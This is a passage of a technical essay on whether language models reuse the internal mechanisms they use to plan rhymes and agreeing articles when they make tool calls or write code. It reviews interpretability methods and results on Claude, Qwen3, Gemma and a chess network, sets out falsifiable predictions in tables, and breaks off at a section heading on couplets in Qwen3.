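# Testing whether language models reuse text-planning mechanisms for tool calls and code execution

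## Background: how a model writes, calls tools and is examined from inside

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It generates one token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at a time and fixes each token before computing the next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the network's internal numbers to try to work out how it produces these tokens. One of the field's better-known findings is that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, can choose "rabbit" as a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with that word (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic, 2025).

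Models now do much of their work through other software. They query databases, run terminal commands and write programs that a computer executes. A model doing this work often has to account for text that it will not write itself, such as the output of a command.

### From one token to the next

At each step, the model uses all the text so far, called its context, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again.

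Nearly all current language models are transformers. Inside a transformer every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, also known as the hidden state. At the bottom of the network this vector encodes little more than the token itself, and each layer then reads the vector and adds something to it. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, layer $l$ does so in two steps (they leave out a rescaling operation):

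$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^l_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from an attention block, the second from a feed-forward block, or MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and what a layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer removes it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one component's contribution or add one from outside, then run the rest of the network. Most of the methods described below rely on this.

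The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a table of weights,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, $d$ is the size of the head, and each row of $A$ gives how much one position draws on every other. The mask $M$ sets the weight of all later positions to zero.

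Because of that mask, the state at any position depends only on the text up to that point. If the state at the end of a poem's first line contains information about the last word of the second, the model must have computed that information in advance. Attention can then carry it to later positions, so a plan formed at one token can affect many later tokens.

### A tool call, token by token

To open a web page or run a program, a language model writes a request in an agreed format, called a tool call. Other software, called the harness, can act on the request and put the resulting text, called the tool result, back into the context. The operation may run on the developer's own computer or on the model provider's servers, but Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model itself never runs anything.

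A guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, contains a short example. In Hugging Face's *Tool use* the context opens with an instruction to answer weather queries in the local unit, the descriptions of two tools, and a user's question about the current temperature in Paris. One tool, `get_current_temperature`, takes a location and a unit. The other, `get_current_wind_speed`, takes only a location. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters then writes, between two markers that open and close a tool call:

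`{"arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}, "name": "get_current_temperature"}`

The model produces all of these tokens one at a time, then a token that ends its turn, and generation stops. The harness parses the request, runs the function and appends the result, the string "22", to the context. It then runs the model again on the longer context, and the model writes a sentence telling the user that it is 22°C in Paris.

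The number 22 occurs twice. The harness inserted the first 22 for the model to read, so the model's own prediction at that point had no effect on the text. The model wrote the second 22 itself. This will complicate some experiments, because an internal state that seems to represent a tool result in advance might instead represent the sentence in which the model repeats it.

The transformer processes both tool calls and their results as tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* shows the flat text that Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, receives after a call to multiply 2 by 3. The result, 6, appears inside a user turn. Anthropic's interface does much the same in the *Handle tool calls* example, where the result for San Francisco, "15 degrees", comes back in a message with the user role. Tool results pass through the same layers as all other tokens, and the model can attend to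 them from any later position.

In the Paris example, the guide's temperature function is a stub that returns 22 for any city. The context doesn't show this, because it includes only the function's name, its arguments and their types, and a description. Any expectation about the result has to come from those and from what the model has learned about Paris. The example's format also puts the arguments before the tool's name, whereas Qwen3's format puts the name first. Only the temperature tool accepts a unit, so once the model has written "unit", its choice of tool is visible, although the name is still several tokens away. This looks like planning for a later token, but it may not be, because a question about temperature is enough on its own to suggest a unit.

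### Text the model reads and text it learns to predict

If an internal state represents a plan to write "rabbit", the model can carry out that plan by writing the word. To get a particular tool result, the model must choose a call that makes outside software return it, and it may choose the wrong one. Similarly, the model writes a program's source code, but what the code does when it runs depends on the computer, the inputs and any mistakes in the code.

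Training can also treat tool output differently from text the model writes. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in a large body of text, whoever wrote it. That text includes terminal sessions pasted into forums, tutorials that print a program and then its output, and error logs, so the model practises predicting what follows a command. Fine-tuning for tool use often leaves out this practice. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematical problems with a code interpreter, excludes the interpreter's output from the loss, the error that training reduces, so that the model does not memorise it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) does the same in reinforcement learning for a model that queries databases. *ReToolSQL* argues that training on the returned rows would reward memorising the database and corrupt the learning signal with tokens the model did not generate. The model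 can still attend to the rows, so it can use them in later steps.

What this omission does to a model is something Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, measured. Their fine-tuning data consisted of 50,000 terminal sessions in which about 45% of the tokens were terminal output. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the tokens that the agent wrote and $\mathcal{O}$ for those that the terminal returned, they trained on the loss

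$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i\in\mathcal{O}} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|\mathcal{A}| + \lambda|\mathcal{O}|}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ is the usual practice, and $\lambda = 1$ counts both kinds of token equally. On 300 held-out sessions, the Qwen3 model trained with $\lambda = 0$ predicted terminal output worse than it had before fine-tuning, across most of the sequence. The one trained with $\lambda = 1$ predicted this output better, including error lines and shell prompts.

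Qwen3 must have been able to predict terminal output to some degree beforehand, because otherwise it could not have lost that skill. Pretraining is the most likely source, though the experiment did not trace it. Zhang and colleagues also compared the updates that training on each of the two kinds of token would produce. At the start these pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 would mean identical directions), but within 10 to 20 training steps the similarity had fallen to the level of noise. Predicting both kinds of token may simply have required the same adjustment to the format of the transcripts, so the early similarity does not establish a shared mechanism.

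A model may learn to anticipate tool results even when the training loss excludes them. Training still reinforces any internal state that helps the model choose a good call, and a rough expectation of what the call will return could be such a state.

### Instruments for reading a state

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states, such as which tool the model is about to call. Researchers often report its success as AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about the property in a form that a simple classifier can extract. However, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, probes are known to pick up information that plays no part in the model's output.

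A probe requires the researcher to choose beforehand what to look for, whereas features are an attempt to find the model's own concepts without specifying them first. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder therefore expresses a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction is a feature. A transcoder also produces features, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input $h$. It computes $z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$, in which most entries are zero, and predicts the output as $W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

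An active feature is evidence that the model represents the labelled concept at that position, if the label is right and the dictionary is good. The second condition is less certain than it sounds. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a critique of causal claims in interpretability, cites experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Any claim that the same feature is active in a poem and in a tool call therefore depends partly on the dictionary used.

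In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis from single features to chains of features. They replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, hold the attention weights fixed at their values on a given prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one by multiplying the source's activation by the strength of its connection to the target. The resulting attribution graph runs from the prompt's tokens through features to the output. A clear path in the graph shows how this substitute model computes the answer, which is only a hypothesis about how the original does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also shows what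 information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. That is a large part of what needs explaining when a plan represented at one token takes effect twenty tokens later.

### Instruments for changing a state

The remaining methods intervene on the model while it runs. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state. If the output changes as predicted, the vector's direction is sufficient to alter the behaviour. *Mechanist* (2026), a library of interpretability methods, classifies steering results as this kind of evidence. The model may still use a different mechanism to produce the behaviour when it isn't steered. Ablation sets a component or feature to zero or to an average value. If the behaviour then disappears, it depended on that component or feature, at least on the inputs tested. Strong activation doesn't establish this dependence, because a component can be very active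 without contributing to the behaviour.

Hanna and Ameisen tested ablation and amplification on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen3 should continue with "an accountant". Features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been getting it right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where it had been getting it wrong. Zeroing randomly chosen features also sometimes did damage, but amplifying random features did not help, so the improvement from amplification is more telling than the damage from ablation.

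Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. If the second run's output shifts towards the first's, the copied state carries something that causes the difference between them. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed its "Texas" features and switched on "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Such results can vary with the prompts, how much is copied and the measure of success. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats this caution for patching on code.

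Even a clean intervention can leave the mechanism open to dispute. Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. One assumption they list for patching is that the copied state does not activate a parallel circuit that would otherwise have stayed inactive. This assumption could fail when a state is copied from a poem into a tool call, because the call might change through a route that ordinary tool calls never take. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that these tests establish only what matters on a specified distribution of inputs. Showing that a direction controls rhymes therefore does not establish that it affects tool calls.

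### Why a decodable token need not be a planned one

Hanna and Ameisen describe a hypothetical model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. If a probe is trained on the model's hidden state just after it writes 2, the probe will soon predict the number after next correctly every time. The state only needs to encode that the last number was 2, because the probe can learn that 6 comes two steps after 2. The model does not need to represent 6 to write 4.

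If the researcher ablates the direction that the probe found in the number-sequence example, the model loses its place and may well fail to write 4. Someone who took the direction to mean "6 is coming" would wrongly conclude that a plan for 6 had shaped the 4. An intervention is therefore informative only where the same text so far can lead to different later tokens. Couplets meet this condition because "grab it" rhymes with both "habit" and "rabbit", but in the number sequence the text so far determines the later numbers.

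Tool results can easily resemble the number sequence. A probe trained on weather requests for many cities might predict the temperature before the call because the hidden state encodes "Paris" and Paris is usually mild. To show more than that, an experimenter would have to change the result the model expects without changing the request, and see whether the call changes.

Models can take account of what a tool or a program is likely to do, but it is unclear whether they do so with the same internal mechanism that they use to write a line of verse towards its rhyme. Here the mechanism would have to represent a result or a behaviour that the model does not write itself. If models do reuse it, a further question is whether they first learned it on ordinary text.

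## Stating the reuse claim so that it can fail

A test for reuse needs a definition of planning that a model can fail to meet. Hanna and Ameisen set two causal conditions. For forward planning, the model must have an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at least two tokens later. For backward planning, the same representation must also cause the model to write a context in which $t$ fits.

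Their example is a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation of "Austin" also helped cause "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was. The "accountant" features described earlier meet both criteria, since they also make "an" more likely.

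Few sentences contain a word like "an" that reveals the plan. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) define the two stages in nearly the same way and add a measure for longer stretches of text. They take a couplet that the model has written and remove the first line and the last word of the second, such as "trick" in "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The model then completes the remaining fragment. If it produces the original rhyme sound more often than chance, the remaining words must have been leading to that sound, because the fragment contains nothing to rhyme with.

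A successful probe meets neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen asked several models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the model's state at the end of the prompt. On Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer. They then patched that position, replacing its state in all layers with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other animal, and most kept the original one. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses "planning-compatible representation" for one that a probe can detect and "causally active planning site" for a position where patching changes the outcome. It found that probes could decode a couplet's rhyme at the line break in three model families, but only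 Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

### When the model cannot write the target

Suppose now that the target is a tool result. Let $z$ be the internal state, $c$ the call, $r$ the result, and $w$ whatever the tool consults, such as a file system or a weather service. If a researcher sets the state to a chosen value, written $\mathrm{do}(z)$, the probability of a result is

$$P(r \mid \mathrm{do}(z), w) = \sum_c P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(z))\, P(r \mid c, w).$$

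Only the first factor depends on $z$, so the state can change the result only by changing the call. Text is different, because a representation of "Austin" can cause the model to write "Austin" without changing the earlier word "is". Forward planning for tool results therefore requires backward planning, and a test should look for an effect on the call.

An expected result can affect a tool call even if it never occurs. A model might expect `cat server.log` to print thousands of lines and write `tail -n 20 server.log` instead, to get only the last twenty. The expectation affects the call even though it is about a command the model never writes. If the log has only twelve lines, the expectation was wrong but still affected the call. Experiments should therefore compare the call with the result the model expected, which may differ from the one the tool returned.

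Models tend to call tools for information they lack, such as the current temperature in Paris. Before the call, a model could usefully represent the kind of result that will come back (a temperature, a long listing, an error message), but probably not the exact value. An experiment that looks for the exact value could therefore find nothing even if the model plans.

The possible targets can be ordered by how much lies between the model's internal state and the target. The nearest is a word in prose, which the model writes itself. The model also writes each token in code, but the language's rules tie that token to others. For example, a program that will call `np.mean` needs an earlier line that imports `np`. A tool's name and arguments are also the model's own output, but they trigger an event outside the model. A tool's result depends on that event as well. A program's behaviour is furthest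 away, because it depends on many lines of code together and may never appear in the context. Two programs can also behave identically without sharing a line. Evidence that a model plans for a nearer target is no evidence that it plans for a further one, so a model that plans its variable names may have no representation of what its program will do.

### Sharing a representation and sharing a mechanism

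"Reuse" could mean that the same feature represents the target in prose and in a tool call (a shared representation), or that the same components use the target to shape the choices that come before it in both (a shared mechanism). Only a shared mechanism would show that the model reuses how it plans text, and a shared representation is easy to find by accident.

The planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found appear to represent the planned word, whether or not the model is planning. A "rabbit" feature would be active in a couplet, in a question about pets and in the call `search("rabbit food")`. Finding it active in all three would show that the model has one concept of a rabbit. In their Spanish test, where the model had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, the features responded to the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender to base the choice on.

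Training can also produce a feature at positions where nothing uses it. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) attribute this partly to circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so when training strengthens the weights that compute a feature where it helps, those weights may compute it elsewhere too. They trained a small transformer on moves from the game Othello and probed it for the contents of each square. The probes did better on squares that affected which moves were legal next, but they also recovered the irrelevant squares. For the irrelevant squares, the training signal from the immediate next move was indistinguishable from zero, while the signal from circuit sharing was positive. A feature that helps to plan rhymes could likewise be active during a tool call without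 affecting it.

A mechanism includes the steps between the target and the choice. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated their interventions on "accountant"-type features while holding all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker, so the planning features worked largely through others, such as features that promote "a" or "an". Tool calls can't share that last step, because an article doesn't select a command, but they could share an earlier step, the routing that lets later positions retrieve the target. In Gemma-3-27B, *Where's the Plan?* traced most of this routing for rhymes to five attention heads. If tool calls reuse the mechanism, disabling such heads should also weaken the link between an expected result and the call.

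### Four other explanations

The model's internal state before a tool call may reflect only the topic of the request, as in the weather probe example earlier. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) ran into a version of this problem while looking for futures a model had considered and rejected. Gemma-4-31B read a description of a small graph with two opening moves, A and B, and rewards at the ends of the branches, and had to name the better move. Sion then used a probe to try to identify a state on the branch the model had not chosen. The first design used the last state on that branch, but in all 300 pilot graphs this was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt.

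Sion changed the target to the second state on the branch and tested pairs of graphs, counting a success only if the probe was right on both. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, about what guessing among six candidates would give. A baseline that used only seven simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. The failure is weak evidence about whether Gemma represents rejected futures, because this kind of probe could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. The baseline is more useful for tool calls, because if the words of a request alone predict the result as well as the hidden state does, the probe has found nothing beyond the topic.

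The model may instead have worked out the answer earlier and stored it. In the Texas example, it could look up "Austin" once and keep it until needed. Similarly, it may have seen many transcripts in which `tail` follows a mention of a log, and may choose that command without estimating how long the output would be. Sion distinguishes information about a possible future from the computation that constructs it and from its causal influence on the choice. A stored prediction can therefore guide a choice without any simulation at that moment. The reuse claim requires only the causal influence, so a remembered expectation would count if it changed the call, but a stored answer that has no effect until the model writes it out would not. To distinguish an expectation from a habit, an experimenter could invent a tool, describe what it returns, and then reverse the description while keeping the request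 the same.

#### By-product or preparation

Useful information about later tokens may also be a by-product of predicting the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. They contrasted it with pre-caching, in which the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. To distinguish the two, they used myopic training, which stops the error at each token from influencing how the model learns to compute hidden states at earlier positions. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but it isn't trained to make them useful for later tokens.

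They first built a task that calls for preparation. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is either 0 or 1, and must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

The sine of the current number isn't needed at the current position but may be useful at any of the next ten. With the switch on 30% of the time, a normally trained two-layer transformer reached a scaled loss of 0.003, while a myopically trained one reached 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes also found the sine in the normal model's hidden state before it was needed. So transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

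On ordinary text, normal training did only slightly better than myopic training. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explained most of what small language models do, but that pre-caching mattered more in larger ones, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested, which is tiny by current standards. Scale may not be the only factor, because Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap between normal and myopic training (2.53 against 3.29) in very small models trained on children's stories.

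In March 2026 Rofin and colleagues took the question to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. They ablated one feature at a time at a position $i$ and measured how far the model's predictions moved at each later token. Writing $d_j$ for the shift in the prediction of token $j$, they computed

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}.$$

A high $Q$ means that the feature matters more for later tokens than for the next one, which suggests pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the hidden state, and found that the maps relied less on high-$Q$ features than on low-$Q$ ones. They took this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

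That conclusion is too strong for planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. An "accountant" feature at the word "is" helps to predict the next token, "an". Ordinary next-token training rewards this directly, so the feature is a breadcrumb, but it also meets both conditions for planning. Planning can be distinguished from breadcrumbs only when a state forms well before it has any use, for example at the end of a user's request, twenty tokens before the argument it will affect. The Gemma 2 result is also an average over general text. Features with extremely high or low values of $Q$ were more often about code and other formal text than other features were, so code may not follow the average.

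#### A separate circuit for each task

Models may also plan for tool calls with mechanisms they don't use for prose. Hanna and Ameisen lean towards separate mechanisms for the tasks they studied. They found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and expect a model to learn planning piecemeal, starting with the cases that reduce its training loss most.

How far ahead a model plans varies with the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through random graphs. They compressed the model's computation over the prompt into one short code and its final state at each generated token into another, then measured how much information the two codes shared. In the grammar, the shared information had dropped to about a fifth by the tenth generated token. In path-finding it stayed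 high, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, as though the model had worked back from the goal.

The prompt code also contained information about correct paths that the model did not take. With ordinary next-token training, it shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with a decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on longer paths. None of this is causal evidence. Because the grammar and the graphs were learned by separate models, the results also don't show whether one model trained on both would use one mechanism or two.

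### Look-ahead without any prose

The best evidence for a separate origin comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a position in a sequence. They switched off the engine's external search, so the network picked each move in a single pass. The network had learned from an earlier model's tree searches, and its training data contained no prose.

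They chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. They then patched in activations, one square at a time, from a slightly altered board on which Leela preferred a different move. Patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential square other than that one, the first move's destination and the altered square reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average.

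One attention head often carried information from the later move's square to the earlier one's. Setting the single attention weight linking those squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from attending to the later move's square, which should hide that move's consequences, reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles used for this test.

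The opponent's reply is the closest thing here to a tool result, since it comes between two of the player's moves and the player doesn't choose it. But the square of that reply was not similarly important. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, and suggest that the reply may usually have been obvious. The result is therefore good evidence that a network can represent its own later move and use it to choose an earlier one, but weaker evidence that it represents the opponent's reply. Leela's squares can also all attend to one another, unlike a language model's tokens.

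Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the finding to as many as seven moves ahead and found similar mechanisms at different distances. Cruz also found signs that Leela considers several lines of play. How far Leela looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. A language model might similarly represent that a command will fail and write it anyway, so a bad call doesn't prove that the model didn't anticipate the failure.

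Leela learned to look ahead from chess alone, so a language model could in principle learn to look ahead from tool use alone. Finding look-ahead in tool calls would therefore not show that the model learned it from text.

### Results that would refute each claim

A failed search counts against a claim only if the same method succeeds where the answer is known. With that proviso, the claims and their rivals make different predictions:

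| Claim | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model plans a word in prose | Changing the state changes the later word and the words leading to it | The later word changes but the words before it do not adapt |
| The model plans towards a tool result | With the request fixed, changing the expected result changes the call to suit | The call stays the same, or changes in ways unrelated to the new expectation |
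| The model plans towards a program's behaviour | Changing the state changes what the code does; differently worded programs with the same behaviour share the state | The state follows the wording of the code and not its behaviour |
| Prose and tool calls share a representation | One feature stands for the target, and has an effect, in both | Different features stand for it, or the common feature has no effect in one of them |
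| Prose and tool calls share a mechanism | Disabling the components that fit earlier words to a planned word also unlinks the call from the expected result | The link survives, or the damage extends to everything the model writes |
| The model learned the mechanism on text first | During training, the components work for prose before they work for tool calls | They work for tool calls first, or tool calls develop their own |
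| Rival: the state reflects only the topic | The words of the request predict the result as well as the state does | With the request fixed, the state follows a change in what the tool will return |
| Rival: the answer is merely stored | Changing the state affects only later text that repeats the answer | Changing the state changes the call |
| Rival: the state is a by-product of next-token prediction | The effect survives myopic training | The effect needs a state that forms long before it is useful, and myopic training removes it |
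| Rival: each task has its own circuit | Disabling the prose components leaves planning in tool calls intact | Disabling them impairs planning in both, and little else |

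## Finding a plan in ordinary text

A model can reuse its text planning for tool calls only if it plans text. If it writes couplets without planning them, an experimenter will find no shared planning components, whether or not the model plans its tool calls. The experimenter therefore needs a model and a kind of sentence for which other experiments have already shown planning.

### The couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

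Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced an attribution graph back from "rabbit", they found important parts of it on the newline token, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the topic jointly favouring "rabbit" once it reached the end of the line.

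In the graph, features active at "it" switch on features for the rhyme sound, which in turn switch on features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then feed "say rabbit" features at the position just before the final word. Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They turned down the "rabbit" and "habit" features and turned up a "green" feature found in a different poem. They tried this at each token, and only the intervention at the newline changed the probability of the final word.

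They then looked for an effect on the words in between. A graph traced back from "like" contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku instead wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit". The two lines differ from the fourth word on, so the state at the newline affected the sentence well before its end.

Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and 70% of the new lines ended with the injected word. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, Haiku had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The injected word overrode the rhyme with "light" in both cases, but both lines lead naturally to that word. Other lines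 led to it less naturally, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their dictionary of 30 million features may have lacked the relevant ones, or Haiku may not always plan. The injection test can't show which explanation is right, because Haiku will follow a plan the researchers inject whether or not it had made one of its own.

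### Editing a description of the plan in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 with a method that needs no dictionary of features. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One of them, the verbalizer (AV), receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor (AR), reads only the description and tries to recover the state. Training minimises the average error

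$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2 .$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when its descriptions allow a closer reconstruction. The formula does not require the descriptions to be readable or truthful, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries written by another Claude model. The finished autoencoders account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

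At the newline after "grab it", the description of Opus 4.6's state mentioned a rabbit again and again. It also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was nowhere in the prompt. Because descriptions contain such inventions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this one by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results. This gave them a steering vector, which they added to the state at the newline, at one layer only:

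$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One steered line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some outputs were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

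The state at the newline influences the last word in Opus 4.6 too. The evidence that it also shapes the earlier words is weaker, since "like a ferocious" would suit a rabbit about as well as a mouse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the whole state at the newline with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan, but changed nothing in Opus 4.6. They suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be partly lost in the reconstruction. If larger models do spread their plans over several tokens, an experiment that intervenes on a single token before a tool call could miss the plan.

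### Articles and verbs that depend on a later word

Only Anthropic can intervene inside Claude, so anyone else needs an open model. Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest tasks, the model must choose a small word that agrees with a noun or number it hasn't written yet. They measured recall for each form of the word, which is how often the model chose that form when it was needed. In each task, one form is more common and models do well on it by default, so the less common form is the better test.

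| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | "an": zero at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B, above 0.8 at 14B |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | "is": failure at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo (the octopus) | "la": improves with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

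When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, right or wrong, even the small models gave the right number, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog". Poor arithmetic therefore doesn't explain the failures on "is" and "are". These models could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb before it.

To find planning features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked at the features active on the last word of the prompt. They kept those that promoted the expected noun, or for which at least five of the ten most activating texts contained it. Zeroing or boosting these features changed the model's choice almost only where the right answer was "an". This makes sense if the model defaults to "a" and needs a plan only to choose "an". Boosting worked in the 4B and 8B models too. When these models failed to choose "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The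 link from noun to article therefore seems to exist in these models, but its input is often too weak.

The control mentioned earlier, in which Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, rules out the possibility that the direction for "accountant" merely resembles the one that promotes "an". If that were the explanation, boosting would still have helped, but it hurt as often as it helped. When they steered with the same features in children's stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but less often put "a" or "an" in front of it.

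The models show the same pattern with "is 1" as with "an accountant". Hanna and Ameisen cite this against another possible objection, that "an accountant" is in effect one long word and so involves no planning. They reply that "is 1" is a much less plausible unit.

In the Spanish task, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect, perhaps because Qwen3 is weaker in Spanish than in English and Chinese. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and its noun, much like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features between ten Chinese sentences, the measure word changed to the expected one in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Agreement planning therefore occurs in Chinese as well as English, though the Chinese test used only ten sentences.

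### Couplets in the same Qwen3 models

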